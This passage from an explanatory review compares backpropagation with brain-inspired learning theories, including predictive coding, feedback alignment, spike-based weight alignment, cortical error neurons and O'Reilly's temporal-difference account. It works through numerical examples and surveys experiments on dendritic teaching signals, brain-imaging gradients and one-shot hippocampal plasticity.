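Before settling, *h* is 3 and the energy is 12.5, the same as the loss. Settling lowers *h* to 1.82, where the hidden error is −1.18 and the output error is −0.29. Both are negative because each error is the actual value minus the predicted one. The hidden error is 4 times the output error, just as 20 is 4 times 5 in backpropagation. This is because, at the minimum, the hidden neuron's own error pulls *h* up towards 3 exactly as hard as the output error, passed back through *w₂*, pulls it down. The errors therefore satisfy backpropagation's formula without a separate backward calculation.

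However, the activity has moved from 3 to 1.82, so the resulting changes are much smaller than the gradient and point about 8° away from it. This difference disappears under special conditions.

| Method | Change to *w₁* | Change to *w₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with backpropagation | −40 | −15 |
| Predictive coding, output held at 7 | −2.35 | −0.54 |
| Same, output error counted at 1/1,000 strength, changes multiplied by 1,000 | −39.4 | −14.7 |
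| Same, predictions frozen at 3 and 12 | −40 | −15 |

The weak push on the output in the third row, as in equilibrium propagation, works because the hidden activity barely moves. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) reported the first match with backpropagation of this kind, for networks whose prediction errors weaken exponentially with depth. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2023) later derived this result, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning from the single principle that the activity moves only infinitesimally from its starting point.

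The match in the last row is exact but less natural. With the predictions frozen, the output error stays at −5 and the hidden neuron has to settle at −17 to reach an error of −20. The synapse *w₂* must then multiply the output error by 3, the hidden neuron's earlier activity, so the problem of storing activity returns. In another exact version, the hidden neuron moves in a single step of size 1, and *w₂* changes before the step and *w₁* after it, so something in the brain would have to time each layer's learning.

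Beren Millidge, who led several of these studies, came to regard the search for such matches as largely a dead end. In *Thoughts on future of PC* (2023), he argues that the assumptions needed for a match turn the algorithm into "essentially a bad version of backprop" with the same biological implausibilities. One of these is weight transport, because the output error still has to return through a connection of strength 4. Many predictive coding models also pair each error neuron with exactly one other neuron, which Max and colleagues consider biologically implausible.

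### What the equivalence shows

Millidge and colleagues extended the frozen-prediction result to networks of any layout in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*. Astral Codex Ten's *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation* brought a forum post about this paper to a wider audience and described predictive coding as the most plausible current theory of how the brain works. Readers then argued online about the implications.

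One argument was that if the brain uses predictive coding, and predictive coding amounts to backpropagation, then a better algorithm cannot be the reason people learn from few examples. The reason would have to be something else, such as brain size, inborn structure or a long childhood.

Sceptics replied that the paper describes an idealised network and provides little evidence about what the cortex does. Predictive coding belongs to a large family of methods that infer hidden causes from data, in which each part normally computes with local information. Many of these methods do not reduce to backpropagation, and the brain could be using one of them. If people really need less data than networks trained by backpropagation, that is a reason to suspect a different algorithm. Defenders answered that a brain could run something like backpropagation at the level of synapses and use it to learn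 faster ways of learning. The sceptics doubted this, since a slow learner would be slow to acquire the faster methods.

In the paper's experiments, predictive coding took about 100 times as much computation as backpropagation, so some readers doubted that brains would have evolved to use it. Others pointed out that most of that computation goes into simulating the settling step by step, which a physical circuit would not have to do. That is a fair reply for predictive coding in general, but a circuit that simply settles does not freeze its predictions, so it would not produce the exact gradients that started the debate.

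### Letting activity settle before synapses change

Without the special conditions, predictive coding differs from backpropagation, and some researchers think this is an advantage. The activity first settles into the pattern that the network should produce after learning, and the synapses then change so that the network produces this pattern by itself. Yuhang Song and colleagues call this process prospective configuration.

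Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because its ear is injured. Suppose the sight has a strength of 1 and drives one hidden neuron, which drives the two expectations, and all three weights are 1. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. The step sizes below are 0.2 for gradient descent and 0.5 for predictive coding, so that the expected sound falls by about the same amount in both.

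| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of gradient descent | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of predictive coding | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Gradient descent weakens the connection from sight to the hidden neuron. Both expectations depend on this connection, so the bear also loses some of its correct expectation of salmon. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles at 0.67. This makes the smell prediction too low, and the resulting error of 0.33 strengthens the smell synapse in the same step that weakens the shared connection. Gradient descent would repair the smell prediction only on later examples.

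Song and colleagues also compared predictive coding and backpropagation with published learning experiments on people and rats. In one experiment, rats learned to fear a light and a noise that came together before a shock. Experimenters then presented the light alone, without a shock, and the rats became more afraid of the noise, although they had not heard it again. The predictive coding model reproduced this result and the backpropagation model did not. Psychologists have other explanations for such effects, some of which make no claims about synapses, so the match is only modest evidence for this circuit.

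Van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek (2024), in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning*, likewise argue that the algorithm explains patterns of neural activity that backpropagation cannot. Millidge favours this line of work, but found no particular advantage over backpropagation when a network learns from large batches of data. It is more promising for learning from few examples, or from one at a time. In the largest test so far, Kerjan and colleagues also found an advantage to staying near the gradient. On the harder images, pushing the output weakly towards the target worked better than holding it there.

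### Fixed random feedback

Feedback alignment removes the need for matched connections by sending the output error back through fixed random weights, B, instead of a copy of the forward weights. The output weights learn as usual. In the two-weight network, the gradient entry for *w₁* becomes (output error × B) × input, where the exact version has *w₂* in place of B.

The rule can work even when B seems to have the wrong sign. Suppose that both weights start at zero, with B = −1, an input of 2 and a target of 7. The output is too low, and B reverses the error signal, so *w₁* falls below zero and the hidden activity becomes negative. The change in *w₂* depends on the output error times the hidden activity, so *w₂* also becomes negative. Two negative weights give a positive output, and learning with small steps ends at *w₁* = −1.91 and *w₂* = −1.83, where the output is 7. With B = +1, the weights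 reach the same sizes but are both positive. In both cases *w₂* takes the sign of B, so a feedback signal that was arbitrary at the start ends up with the correct sign. Lillicrap and colleagues give the same explanation for large networks, where information about B accumulates in the first layer's weights and then passes into the output weights.

Feedback alignment can learn if, on average, the signal that reaches the hidden neurons lies within 90° of the one backpropagation would send. In simulations, the angle began near 90° and shrank during training, but never reached zero. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of new images and backpropagation 2.4%. With half of its forward and half of its feedback connections removed at random, feedback alignment also misclassified 2.4%.

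Alignment is not guaranteed, though. If the two-weight network starts from its original weights of 1.5 and 4 with B = −1, the loss first rises from 12.5 to about 16, because *w₁* moves the wrong way. It then falls to zero only because *w₂* drops to 1.26 and corrects the output by itself. In an easy task, the output layer can compensate for a poor signal to the layer below, so small tests are a weak guide to performance on harder tasks. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that feedback alignment does poorly on hard visual recognition.

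### Learning the return path

Akrout and colleagues let the feedback weights learn too. One of their two methods adapts a 1994 algorithm by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack, which gives each forward weight and the matching feedback weight the same update and shrinks both slightly at every step. If the forward weight starts at 4 and the feedback weight at 1, the identical updates leave their difference of 3 unchanged, but a decay of 1% per step shrinks it to 0.02 after 500 steps. On ImageNet, both methods learned almost as well as backpropagation.

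However, the forward and feedback weights belong to different synapses, which would not receive identical updates in a noisy brain. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, avoid this problem by inferring the forward weights from the abrupt jump between a neuron just firing and just failing to fire. Their feedback weights became more accurate, and the networks outperformed feedback alignment on four image tasks. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025), in *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*, object that such methods need a separate phase for aligning connections, in which the neurons are stimulated in a special way.

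Gierlich and colleagues propose an alternative, spike-based alignment learning, which uses the neurons' ordinary random firing. Suppose neurons P and Q excite each other, and the connection from P to Q is stronger. Q then tends to fire soon after P, while P takes longer on average to fire after Q. Both synapses are exposed to the same spikes, but each weakens when its sending neuron fires first and strengthens when its receiving neuron fires first. Shorter gaps between spikes cause larger changes.

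If the typical gap is 0.2 time units from P to Q and 0.8 from Q to P, and a gap *t* has an effect of size exp(−*t*), the two effects have sizes 0.82 and 0.45. The synapse from P to Q therefore changes by −0.82 + 0.45 = −0.37 for each pair of gaps, and the synapse from Q to P by +0.37. The changes stop when the two connections are equally strong. If only the feedback synapse follows the rule, it tracks the forward synapse, which can still learn the task. The method also corrects for differences between the neurons, because it equalises the effect of each connection on firing.

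The rule depends on noise, because without random firing a weak synapse might never affect the timing of a spike, so its strength would not show in the timing. The University of Bern's September announcement of the published version, *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), reports that networks using the rule recognized images much better than networks that can't correct mismatched connections, although backpropagation was still the most accurate method.

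The result weakens the in-principle objection about weight transport, since it shows that a synapse can find its partner's strength from local information. Whether real synapses do this is less clear. The required rule is the reverse of the classic spike-timing rule, in which a synapse strengthens when its sending neuron fires first. Experimenters found the classic rule using isolated pairs of spikes, with a second between pairs. O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that even this rule does not generally hold for realistic activity. Alignment learning provides only the return path, so something else has to produce the error that travels along it.

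### Whether the error arrives in time

Most of these algorithms assume that activity and error reach a synapse together. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio, 2025) replaces the separate steps of feedback alignment with continuous equations in which signals spread quickly, synapses change more slowly, and weights decay more slowly still. The network produces outputs and learns at the same time.

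If an input lasts a time T and its error arrives with a delay D, the useful part of the update is proportional to T − D, and zero when D exceeds T. If an input lasts 100 milliseconds and its error arrives 40 milliseconds late, the synapse therefore makes 60% of the full useful change. For the other 40 milliseconds, it combines the error with the wrong input. In simulations with digit images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, accuracy was about 70% when each image partly overlapped with its error. It fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, when the delay matched or exceeded the time each image was shown.

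Deeper networks tolerated less delay when the error travelled back one layer at a time, because the input and the error needed time to pass through each layer. Showing each input for longer helped. The networks were small and did not use spikes, so these experiments do not show how well feedback alignment would work in a cortex. But they imply that, under any theory of this kind, a child who hears the right name of a letter two seconds after guessing wrong can learn from the correction only if the synapses retain a trace of the earlier activity or the brain recreates it.

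### Synapses that combine two signals

Feedback alignment and its relatives share a feature that Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, treat as the basis of learning. A neuron receives its ordinary input through one set of synapses, W, and a second signal through another set, V. Let *p* be its response to the input and *p′* its response to the second signal. The two sets change by

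change in W = η × *p′* × activity of the input neuron − γW

change in V = η × *p* × activity of the second-signal neuron − γV

where η is the learning rate and γ is a rate of decay. Each synapse uses the neuron's response to the other signal. This is heterosynaptic plasticity, in contrast to Hebb's rule, in which a synapse responds to activity that it helped to cause.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that two properties make such a circuit follow a gradient. The first is *stability*, which means that growth and decay balance in V. When they do, V contains a record of the responses *p*, and some algebra gives

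*p′* = φ × H × (gradient of the loss with respect to *p*)

H is the grid V multiplied by its transpose, and φ, the consistency score, is a single number. The second signal pushes a group of neurons down the loss when φ is negative and up when it is positive.

The groups of neurons must therefore also be *consistent*, meaning that their scores all have the same sign. Otherwise, some groups would undo the learning of others. The sign of φ depends on the sum of each neuron's response times its error. In the two-weight network, this product is 3 × 20 = 60 for the hidden neuron and 12 × 5 = 60 for the output neuron. Ziyin and colleagues show that the sum is equal in every layer of any network whose neurons pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Such networks are automatically consistent, and a special group of neurons near the output only has to set the overall sign.

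However, "gradient" has a loose meaning in this theorem. Suppose two neurons respond to an input with 3 and 1, and the gradient for them is (−2, 1), so steepest descent would push them along (2, −1). If V balances exactly for that input, the second signal pushes them along (3, 1), the direction of their own activity. The loss falls, but the push is 45° from steepest descent and moves the second neuron in the wrong direction. H can turn the gradient much as the metrics in the previous section did. A better test of the theory is how well its updates align with the ordinary gradient. In simulated networks with random wiring, the updates came to align with it during training.

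Ziyin and colleagues also simulated the evolution of these circuits. Each circuit had four neurons and had to fit a straight-line relationship. Each neuron could fire at most twice, and each synapse changed by the product of its first and last activity. This was Hebb's rule if the neuron fired once and the two-signal rule if it fired twice. Over 200 generations, connections appeared and disappeared at random, and selection favored the circuits with the lowest loss after 100 training steps. The share of neurons that used the two-signal rule rose from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the updates became more aligned with the gradient. In larger circuits of 100 neurons that started densely wired, the alignment appeared suddenly as connections disappeared.

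The simulation shows that selection can find gradient-like learning without calculating a gradient. But the experimenters scored circuits by how well they learned and gave them a neuron that already held the output error, both large advantages for a four-neuron circuit.

Ziyin and colleagues don't know whether stability is necessary, though their early simulations suggest that it may not always be. They also can't yet explain how consistency emerges in networks that lack it by design, or predict which wiring works best. It is also unclear whether Hebbian or heterosynaptic plasticity dominates in living brains. Because so many circuits fit the theory, they conclude that researchers can learn little from anatomy beyond whether the two kinds of connection exist, which makes the theory hard to refute.

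### Error neurons in the cortex

Max and colleagues propose a more specific model, in which each cortical area has two populations of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Representation neurons, probably in the deep layer 5, carry the network's answer, while error neurons, probably in the upper layers 2 and 3, carry the backpropagated errors. Each error neuron adds up the errors that arrive from another area and multiplies the sum by the slope of its partner representation neurons' activation function, as in backpropagation.

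A representation neuron receives predictions in one compartment and errors in another, and its cell body combines the two. A synapse changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the gap between the cell body's voltage and the voltage that the prediction alone would produce. Suppose the error compartment of the hidden neuron in the two-weight network has a voltage of −20 and contributes 1% of that to the cell body. The gap is −0.2, and the change in *w₁* is proportional to −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, which is one-hundredth of backpropagation's −40. Apart from this scaling, the match with backpropagation becomes exact as the errors' influence on the cell body approaches zero, provided that the areas form a strict hierarchy and each error neuron connects to its own partner.

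In one test, networks with up to five areas learned to imitate a randomly wired network of the same layout. The error-neuron circuits performed as well as networks trained by backpropagation. Two earlier models, which calculate errors inside the dendrites of representation neurons, did worse when errors had to cross more than two areas. However, Max and colleagues found no link between how well their own circuits performed and how closely those circuits followed backpropagation. Some learned well with updates up to 90° away from backpropagation's, so good performance is not evidence that a circuit follows the gradient.

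The model is still idealised in several ways. To save computation, Max and colleagues set the feedback weights to noisy copies of the forward weights instead of letting them learn. Their error neurons can also send negative signals, unlike real excitatory cells. Learning tolerated large differences between representation neurons, but small constant offsets in the error neurons disrupted it because they can reverse the sign of an error. A similar bias in the update electronics limited the transistor circuits from Pennsylvania.

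Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, place the error in the outer dendrites of ordinary excitatory neurons instead of in separate error neurons. Signals from higher areas excite these dendrites, and local inhibitory neurons learn to cancel that excitation while the network produces its answer. When a target then nudges the output, the inhibition no longer matches the excitation, and the difference is the error. This error controls how the synapses below change and also shifts the neuron's own activity, which passes the signal to the next layer down.

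The closer this remainder is to the gradient, the closer the update is to backpropagation's, and a close match depends on precise cancellation. When Galloni and colleagues fixed the synapses onto the dendrite-targeting inhibitory neurons at random values, cancellation failed and the network classified digits poorly. Max and colleagues found failures in the two earlier models, and in at least one of them the cause was similar, but they did not test this newer design. Unlike many rival models, the one by Galloni and colleagues respects the constraint that a synapse cannot switch between excitation and inhibition.

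### Errors as changes over time

Randall O'Reilly proposes that the neocortex computes error gradients without error neurons or separate error compartments. In this theory, each neuron signals its error through a change in its own activity between two moments. The neocortex first produces a prediction, then the actual outcome arrives, and each neuron's activity rises or falls as information about the outcome spreads through connections that run in both directions.

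The timing comes from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the whole cortex. Neurons in one of its regions, the pulvinar, receive many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas, which together produce a prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs from lower areas, and bursts from these inputs make the neurons' activity represent the outcome. The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex, so no neuron has to subtract one from the other. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

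The subtraction happens at the synapse, which can detect a rise in activity by comparing a fast running average with a slow one. If activity doubles from 20 to 40 spikes per second, after 100 milliseconds an average with a time constant of 20 milliseconds has reached 39.9, while one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds has reached only 32.6. The difference of about +7 strengthens the synapse. A fall from 40 to 20 gives about −7 and weakens it, and constant activity at any level gives zero. O'Reilly proposes that the fast average comes from the enzyme CaMKII, which strengthens synapses, and the slow one from a competing enzyme, DAPK1, which weakens them. A 2026 experiment on pairs of neurons found the predicted pattern of changes.

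The method is close to equilibrium propagation, since it also compares two states of one network, and depends on similar conditions. A change at the output moves a hidden neuron by the right amount only if the connections down to that neuron are about as strong as the connections up from it. O'Reilly points to the many two-way connections in the neocortex, but their strengths need not match. The outcome also drives the network at full strength instead of with a weak push, so the method only approximates the gradient even when the connections are symmetric.

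O'Reilly objects to explicit error neurons because predictions, outcomes and errors would need separate populations of neurons and separate pathways, which seems unlikely in tissue as densely interconnected as the neocortex. Max and colleagues value a model that learns continuously, whereas O'Reilly's theory needs the cortex to alternate between two states several times a second. His theory explains learning from outcomes that follow within a fraction of a second, and for longer delays he relies on a separate form of plasticity that keeps a trace at the synapse for several seconds.

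O'Reilly argues by elimination for the larger claim that this is the only adequate theory. Only backpropagation has produced powerful general learning, the argument goes, so the neocortex must approximate it. But large language models learned with exact backpropagation, so their success does not show that an approximation based on differences over time would scale as well. Millidge saw the same lack of scalable alternatives but concluded that the brain is evidence that one exists.

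The theories also predict different behaviour in individual cells. If Max and colleagues are right, a distinct set of neurons should signal errors, and blocking the connections from the upper layers to layer 5 should remove the local error signal that layer 5 cells learn from. In O'Reilly's theory, the same neurons should carry the prediction and then the outcome, and their synapses should respond to the change.

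## What measurements of brains show

Theories of learning in the brain differ in how specific the feedback to each neuron is. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) describes a range from one reward signal for all neurons, through random feedback, to signals tailored to each cell. Recordings rarely distinguish between these theories, because experimenters usually don't know whether the animal would do better if a given neuron fired more or less. Without knowing that, they can't tell whether a signal reaching the neuron is the right correction.

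Some theories also predict errors that no recording could detect. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit errors, which a suitable probe could measure in one part of a cell, from implicit errors, which exist only at the synapse as it compares other signals. Testing for implicit errors requires experiments on how synapses change.

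### Neurons with assigned roles

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided the first problem by assigning the neurons their roles. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but the numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint.

Six mice learned to use their brain activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. In each mouse, the researchers picked eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and randomly split them into two groups, P+ and P−. Activity in the P+ neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the P− neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that chance activity would succeed about half the time. In the second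 week of training, the mice succeeded in 80% of trials.

P− activity fell over the two weeks while P+ activity held steady. Gradient descent on the task error alone would have raised each P+ neuron's activity as much as it lowered each P− neuron's. Francioni and colleagues suggest that the mice found an energy-saving solution, which would mean that the brain's loss or metric also accounts for the energy used in firing.

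To look for teaching signals, the team used a microscope to film calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They filmed each neuron near its cell body and further up its main dendrite, close to the branches that receive feedback from other areas. The two places nearly always lit up together, but not always in the same proportion, so the team measured how much stronger or weaker each dendritic response was than expected from the response near the cell body. Anaesthesia, which reduces feedback from higher areas, lowered this residual.

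The average residuals, in standard deviations, depended on both the neuron's role and the direction in which the error was moving:

| | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ neurons | +0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− neurons | −0.14 | +0.05 |

The differences were small, but the pattern appeared in all six mice. A single signal broadcast to every neuron would have moved both groups the same way, so the result is evidence that cortical neurons receive feedback besides broadcast reward signals like those that perturbation learning uses.

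However, these signals tracked the rate of change of the error, whereas backpropagated signals would track the error itself. Suppose each group has five neurons, the target is a difference of 1 between the groups' average activities, and the loss is half the squared error. When the difference is 0.4, the gradient is −0.12 for each P+ neuron's activity and +0.12 for each P− neuron's. If the difference falls to 0.3, the gradients become −0.14 and +0.14. Backpropagation would therefore push P+ neurons up throughout the trial, and hardest when the error was largest. The measured signals instead swapped between the two groups whenever the error switched between growing and shrinking.

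The dendritic signals might instead drive the neurons' activity without guiding learning. The experimenters designed the task so that the error falls when P+ neurons fire more. If extra input to the outer dendrites helps P+ neurons fire, their dendritic signals will look amplified as the error falls. The pattern remained when the team analysed only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions, which weakens this explanation. But Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals serve moment-to-moment computation and how much they guide changes in synapses. They also don't know whether the signals come from higher areas, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from local circuits.

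The team then tested whether learning needs the signals. In a second set of mice, they used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the cortex's outermost layer, which suppress the outer dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and success in the second week was only 56%. But the light also cut the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies by about 80%. The researchers recalibrated the task to this lower activity so the mice could still succeed, but cortex with so little activity may fail to learn for many other reasons.

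Filming neurons at 15 frames per second cannot distinguish a rapid burst of spikes from a few evenly spaced ones. Burst-dependent theories depend on this distinction, because they hold that a neuron's bursts carry the teaching signal while its overall firing carries the answer. Nobody appears to have tested these theories directly in a learning animal.

Dendrites also carry signals other than errors. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* (2024), mice learned to tell apart two directions of whisker movement, only one of which earned a reward. In the outer dendrites of neurons in the whisker area, selectivity increased equally for both directions. It persisted after the rewards stopped and the mice gave up the task, by which time an error signal should have faded.

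*Change detection in the primate auditory cortex* (2023) reports that in marmosets, a higher auditory area sends prediction errors back to lower ones when an unexpected tone interrupts a series. No one has tested whether these errors change any synapses.

### Errors or targets

Francioni and colleagues note that their results could also fit target learning. In this family of theories, feedback moves a neuron's activity to a target level, and the synapses then learn to produce that activity without the feedback. Prospective configuration works in a similar way.

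*Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025) directly compares target learning with backpropagation. The researchers built a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, in which calcium at each synapse determines whether it strengthens or weakens, and checked it against recordings from layer 5 neurons in slices of mouse cortex. They then worked out what activity each theory predicted in the visual cortex of living mice. The recorded activity matched target learning more closely. *Challenging Backpropagation*, a preprint on the same question, reports a critical discrepancy between learning in the neocortex and standard machine learning.

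The comparison depends on how well the model neuron translates each theory into predictions. The theories also differ partly in degree, since feedback shifts activity slightly in equilibrium propagation and in the circuit of Max and colleagues too. If feedback were found to shift cortical activity a lot, that would count against theories in which the shift is small, but it would not show that the resulting changes point away from the gradient.

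### A model's gradients in human brain activity

Earlier work showed that the activity of image-recognition networks predicts activity in the human visual system, with early layers matching early visual areas and later layers matching higher ones. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gradients that backpropagation computes in such a network also predict brain activity.

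The study used two existing sets of recordings. Eight people had each viewed 10,000 photographs in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which locates brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Four others had viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and tracks the timing of activity much more precisely. The researchers ran the images through DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images, and seven other vision models, recording each model's activity and gradients for every image. They then fitted linear formulas to predict the brain recordings from either the activity or the gradients, and tested the formulas on images left out of the fitting.

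If the brain sends errors down through its visual areas as backpropagation sends them down through a network's layers, the network's gradients should predict brain activity, and should do so later than the network's forward activity does. Gradients from the last layers should match activity in the highest areas first, and gradients from earlier layers should then match activity in progressively lower areas.

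Only the first prediction held. Gradients from all eight models predicted both kinds of recording, and adding them to the forward activity improved the prediction, most of all in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared. But the gradients from DINOv3's different layers all matched the MEG signal best at the same moment, which was also when the last layer's forward activity matched it best. The spatial order was slightly reversed. Areas further from the primary visual cortex tended to match the gradients of earlier layers best, with a correlation of −0.27, compared with +0.35 for forward activity.

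The successful prediction is weak evidence that the brain computes gradients, because a gradient contains a lot of information about the image. Each entry is an activity multiplied by an error, so brain areas that respond to the same features as the network will correlate with the gradient. Raugel and colleagues allowed for this by counting only how much the gradients improved the prediction beyond forward activity alone, but the product of an activity and an error can improve it even when no learning is happening.

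In the two-weight network, for example, with *w₂* at 4, a target of 7 and a hidden activity of *h*, the gradient entry for *w₂* is *h* × (4*h* − 7). For hidden activities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the entries are −3, 2, 15 and 36. Suppose a brain area responds with the square of *h*, giving 1, 4, 9 and 16, and has nothing to do with errors. No linear formula can predict these responses exactly from *h* alone, but adding 7*h* to the gradient entry and dividing by 4 does. The gradient improves the prediction only because it contains *h*².

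The failed predictions are also limited evidence against backpropagation. The study compared the brain with the gradients of particular networks, which have their own layouts and losses and process still images with no feedback during the response. A brain that followed the gradient of a different loss would produce different errors. Most current theories put the errors in particular layers of the cortex or in neurons' dendrites, but neither fMRI nor MEG can separate the layers from one another or the dendrites from the cell body. Poor timing is a less convincing explanation for the failure, because the same MEG recordings did show the forward sequence. The results are stronger evidence against an orderly backward sweep than against theories in which feedback and forward signals mix continuously.

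### Synapses that respond to a change

Theories that compare two states of one network, such as equilibrium propagation and O'Reilly's, make a prediction about single synapses that doesn't require knowing the brain's loss. A synapse should strengthen or weaken according to how activity changes, regardless of its level, whereas ordinary Hebbian rules predict that intense activity should strengthen a synapse most.

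In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second and injected a matching low or high current into the receiving neuron. Each trial lasted 200 milliseconds, and the rate could change halfway through. Half an hour after the tenth trial, they measured how much the strength of the neuron's response had changed.

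| First half | Second half | Predicted change | Strength afterwards (before = 1) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | Stronger | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | Weaker | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 | 25 | None | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | None | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The two changing patterns contain the same pulses in a different order, so a rule that only adds up activity can't explain why they had opposite effects. The difference between their effects, 0.69, is nearly four times its standard error. The difference between the effects of the rising pattern and steady stimulation at 25 pulses is 0.30, only about one and a half times its standard error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that rising activity strengthens a synapse more than steady activity does.

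The result also poses a problem for rules that compare a neuron's cell body with its dendrites, like the one in the model of Max and colleagues. Injected current raises the voltage of the cell body above what the synapses alone would produce, so such a rule would seem to predict strengthening under steady stimulation too. However, a hippocampal slice may not follow the same rules as the neocortex.

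Jang and colleagues call their results critical support for the idea that the neocortex learns by backpropagation, but their experiment doesn't support that strong a claim. They imposed the activity on both sides of the synapse, and the receiving neurons often fired less than intended. The experiment, done in brain slices, shows that a synapse can subtract an earlier state of activity from a later one. For a living brain to learn by backpropagation, the later state would also have to reflect the outcome, and the change in activity would have to reach each neuron with roughly the right sign and size.

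### Learning from one experience

Some hippocampal synapses follow a very different rule from classic spike-timing plasticity, which needs many repetitions and a gap of only milliseconds between spikes. Many neurons in hippocampal area CA1 are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. A place cell can acquire its location in a single pass, after a plateau potential, a long-lasting surge of voltage in its dendrites. *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (2025), a review named after the phenomenon, describes large changes in synaptic strength that happen in one shot and on a timescale of seconds.

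In brain slices, pairing a brief input with an artificial plateau five times roughly tripled the strength of a synapse when the two coincided. The synapse still strengthened when the input ended about three seconds before the plateau, although the input had not made the neuron fire.

Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, showed that plateaus can also move an existing place field, the stretch of track where the cell fires. The researchers recorded the voltage inside single neurons while mice ran laps on a circular treadmill about 185 centimetres long. On a few laps, the researchers injected current to cause a plateau away from the cell's field. In most cases the field moved towards the new spot, and the voltage peaked an average of 20 centimetres from it. Inputs active near the plateau strengthened, while those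 active in the old field, often two to six seconds from the plateau, weakened.

The neuron had been most active in the old field, so its activity might have caused the weakening. Milstein and colleagues tested this by artificially raising or lowering the neuron's voltage, and found that the voltage didn't determine whether synapses strengthened or weakened. In their model, this depends on the synapse's current strength, with weak inputs strengthening and strong ones weakening. The final shape of the field was therefore nearly the same whatever the cell's starting point.

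This isn't necessarily a problem for theories built on many small steps. Too large a step raised the loss of the two-weight network, but a large step is safe if each synapse has its own target. Suppose an input at a certain distance from the plateau should end up with a strength of 0.6, and each plateau closes 90% of the gap. A synapse of 0.2 rises to 0.56, and one of 0.9 falls to 0.63. This is gradient descent with a step size of 0.9 on half the squared distance from 0.6. The step doesn't overshoot because each synapse's loss is a simple bowl that the other synapses don't affect.

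The rule does not explain why a plateau occurs when it does, and credit assignment depends on that timing. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025) treats the input that triggers plateaus, which comes from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, as arriving at roughly random times. Random plateaus could store memories, but they would not correct errors. Jang and colleagues point out that this input can also carry cues that predict reward, in which case plateaus would occur at moments worth remembering.

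Jang and colleagues also suggest that one-shot plasticity could complement gradient-like learning. Slow, error-driven learning would build general internal representations, and plateaus would quickly retrain the neurons that read them out for the task at hand. This retraining resembles training only the output layer of an artificial network, where credit assignment is easy.

The division of labour depends on where the fast rule operates. *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the hippocampus creates non-spatial representations during learning* (2025) shows that the rule also produces non-spatial responses in the hippocampus. Two preprints from November 2025 find it outside the hippocampus. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports it in layer 5 of the neocortex. *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential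 induced plasticity* describes neurons in a higher visual area that abruptly changed what they responded to when mice met a new rewarded stimulus. However, *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (September 2026) still lists as open questions how far the fast rule extends beyond CA1 and under what conditions fast or Hebbian rules dominate.

### Predictions made in advance

A result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory only explains it afterwards, and the record so far is mixed.

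| Theory | Prediction made beforehand | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching signals in dendrites | Each neuron's outer dendrites receive their own signal, separate from its ordinary input | Found in mice, but the signal tracks changes in error |
| One broadcast reward signal | All neurons receive the same signal | Not the pattern in these dendrites; a broadcast could still act alongside |
| Backpropagation as a top-down sweep | Errors follow the forward response, starting in the highest areas | Not found with gradients from vision models |
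| Comparison of two states | Synapses follow the change in activity, not its level | Found in hippocampal slices |

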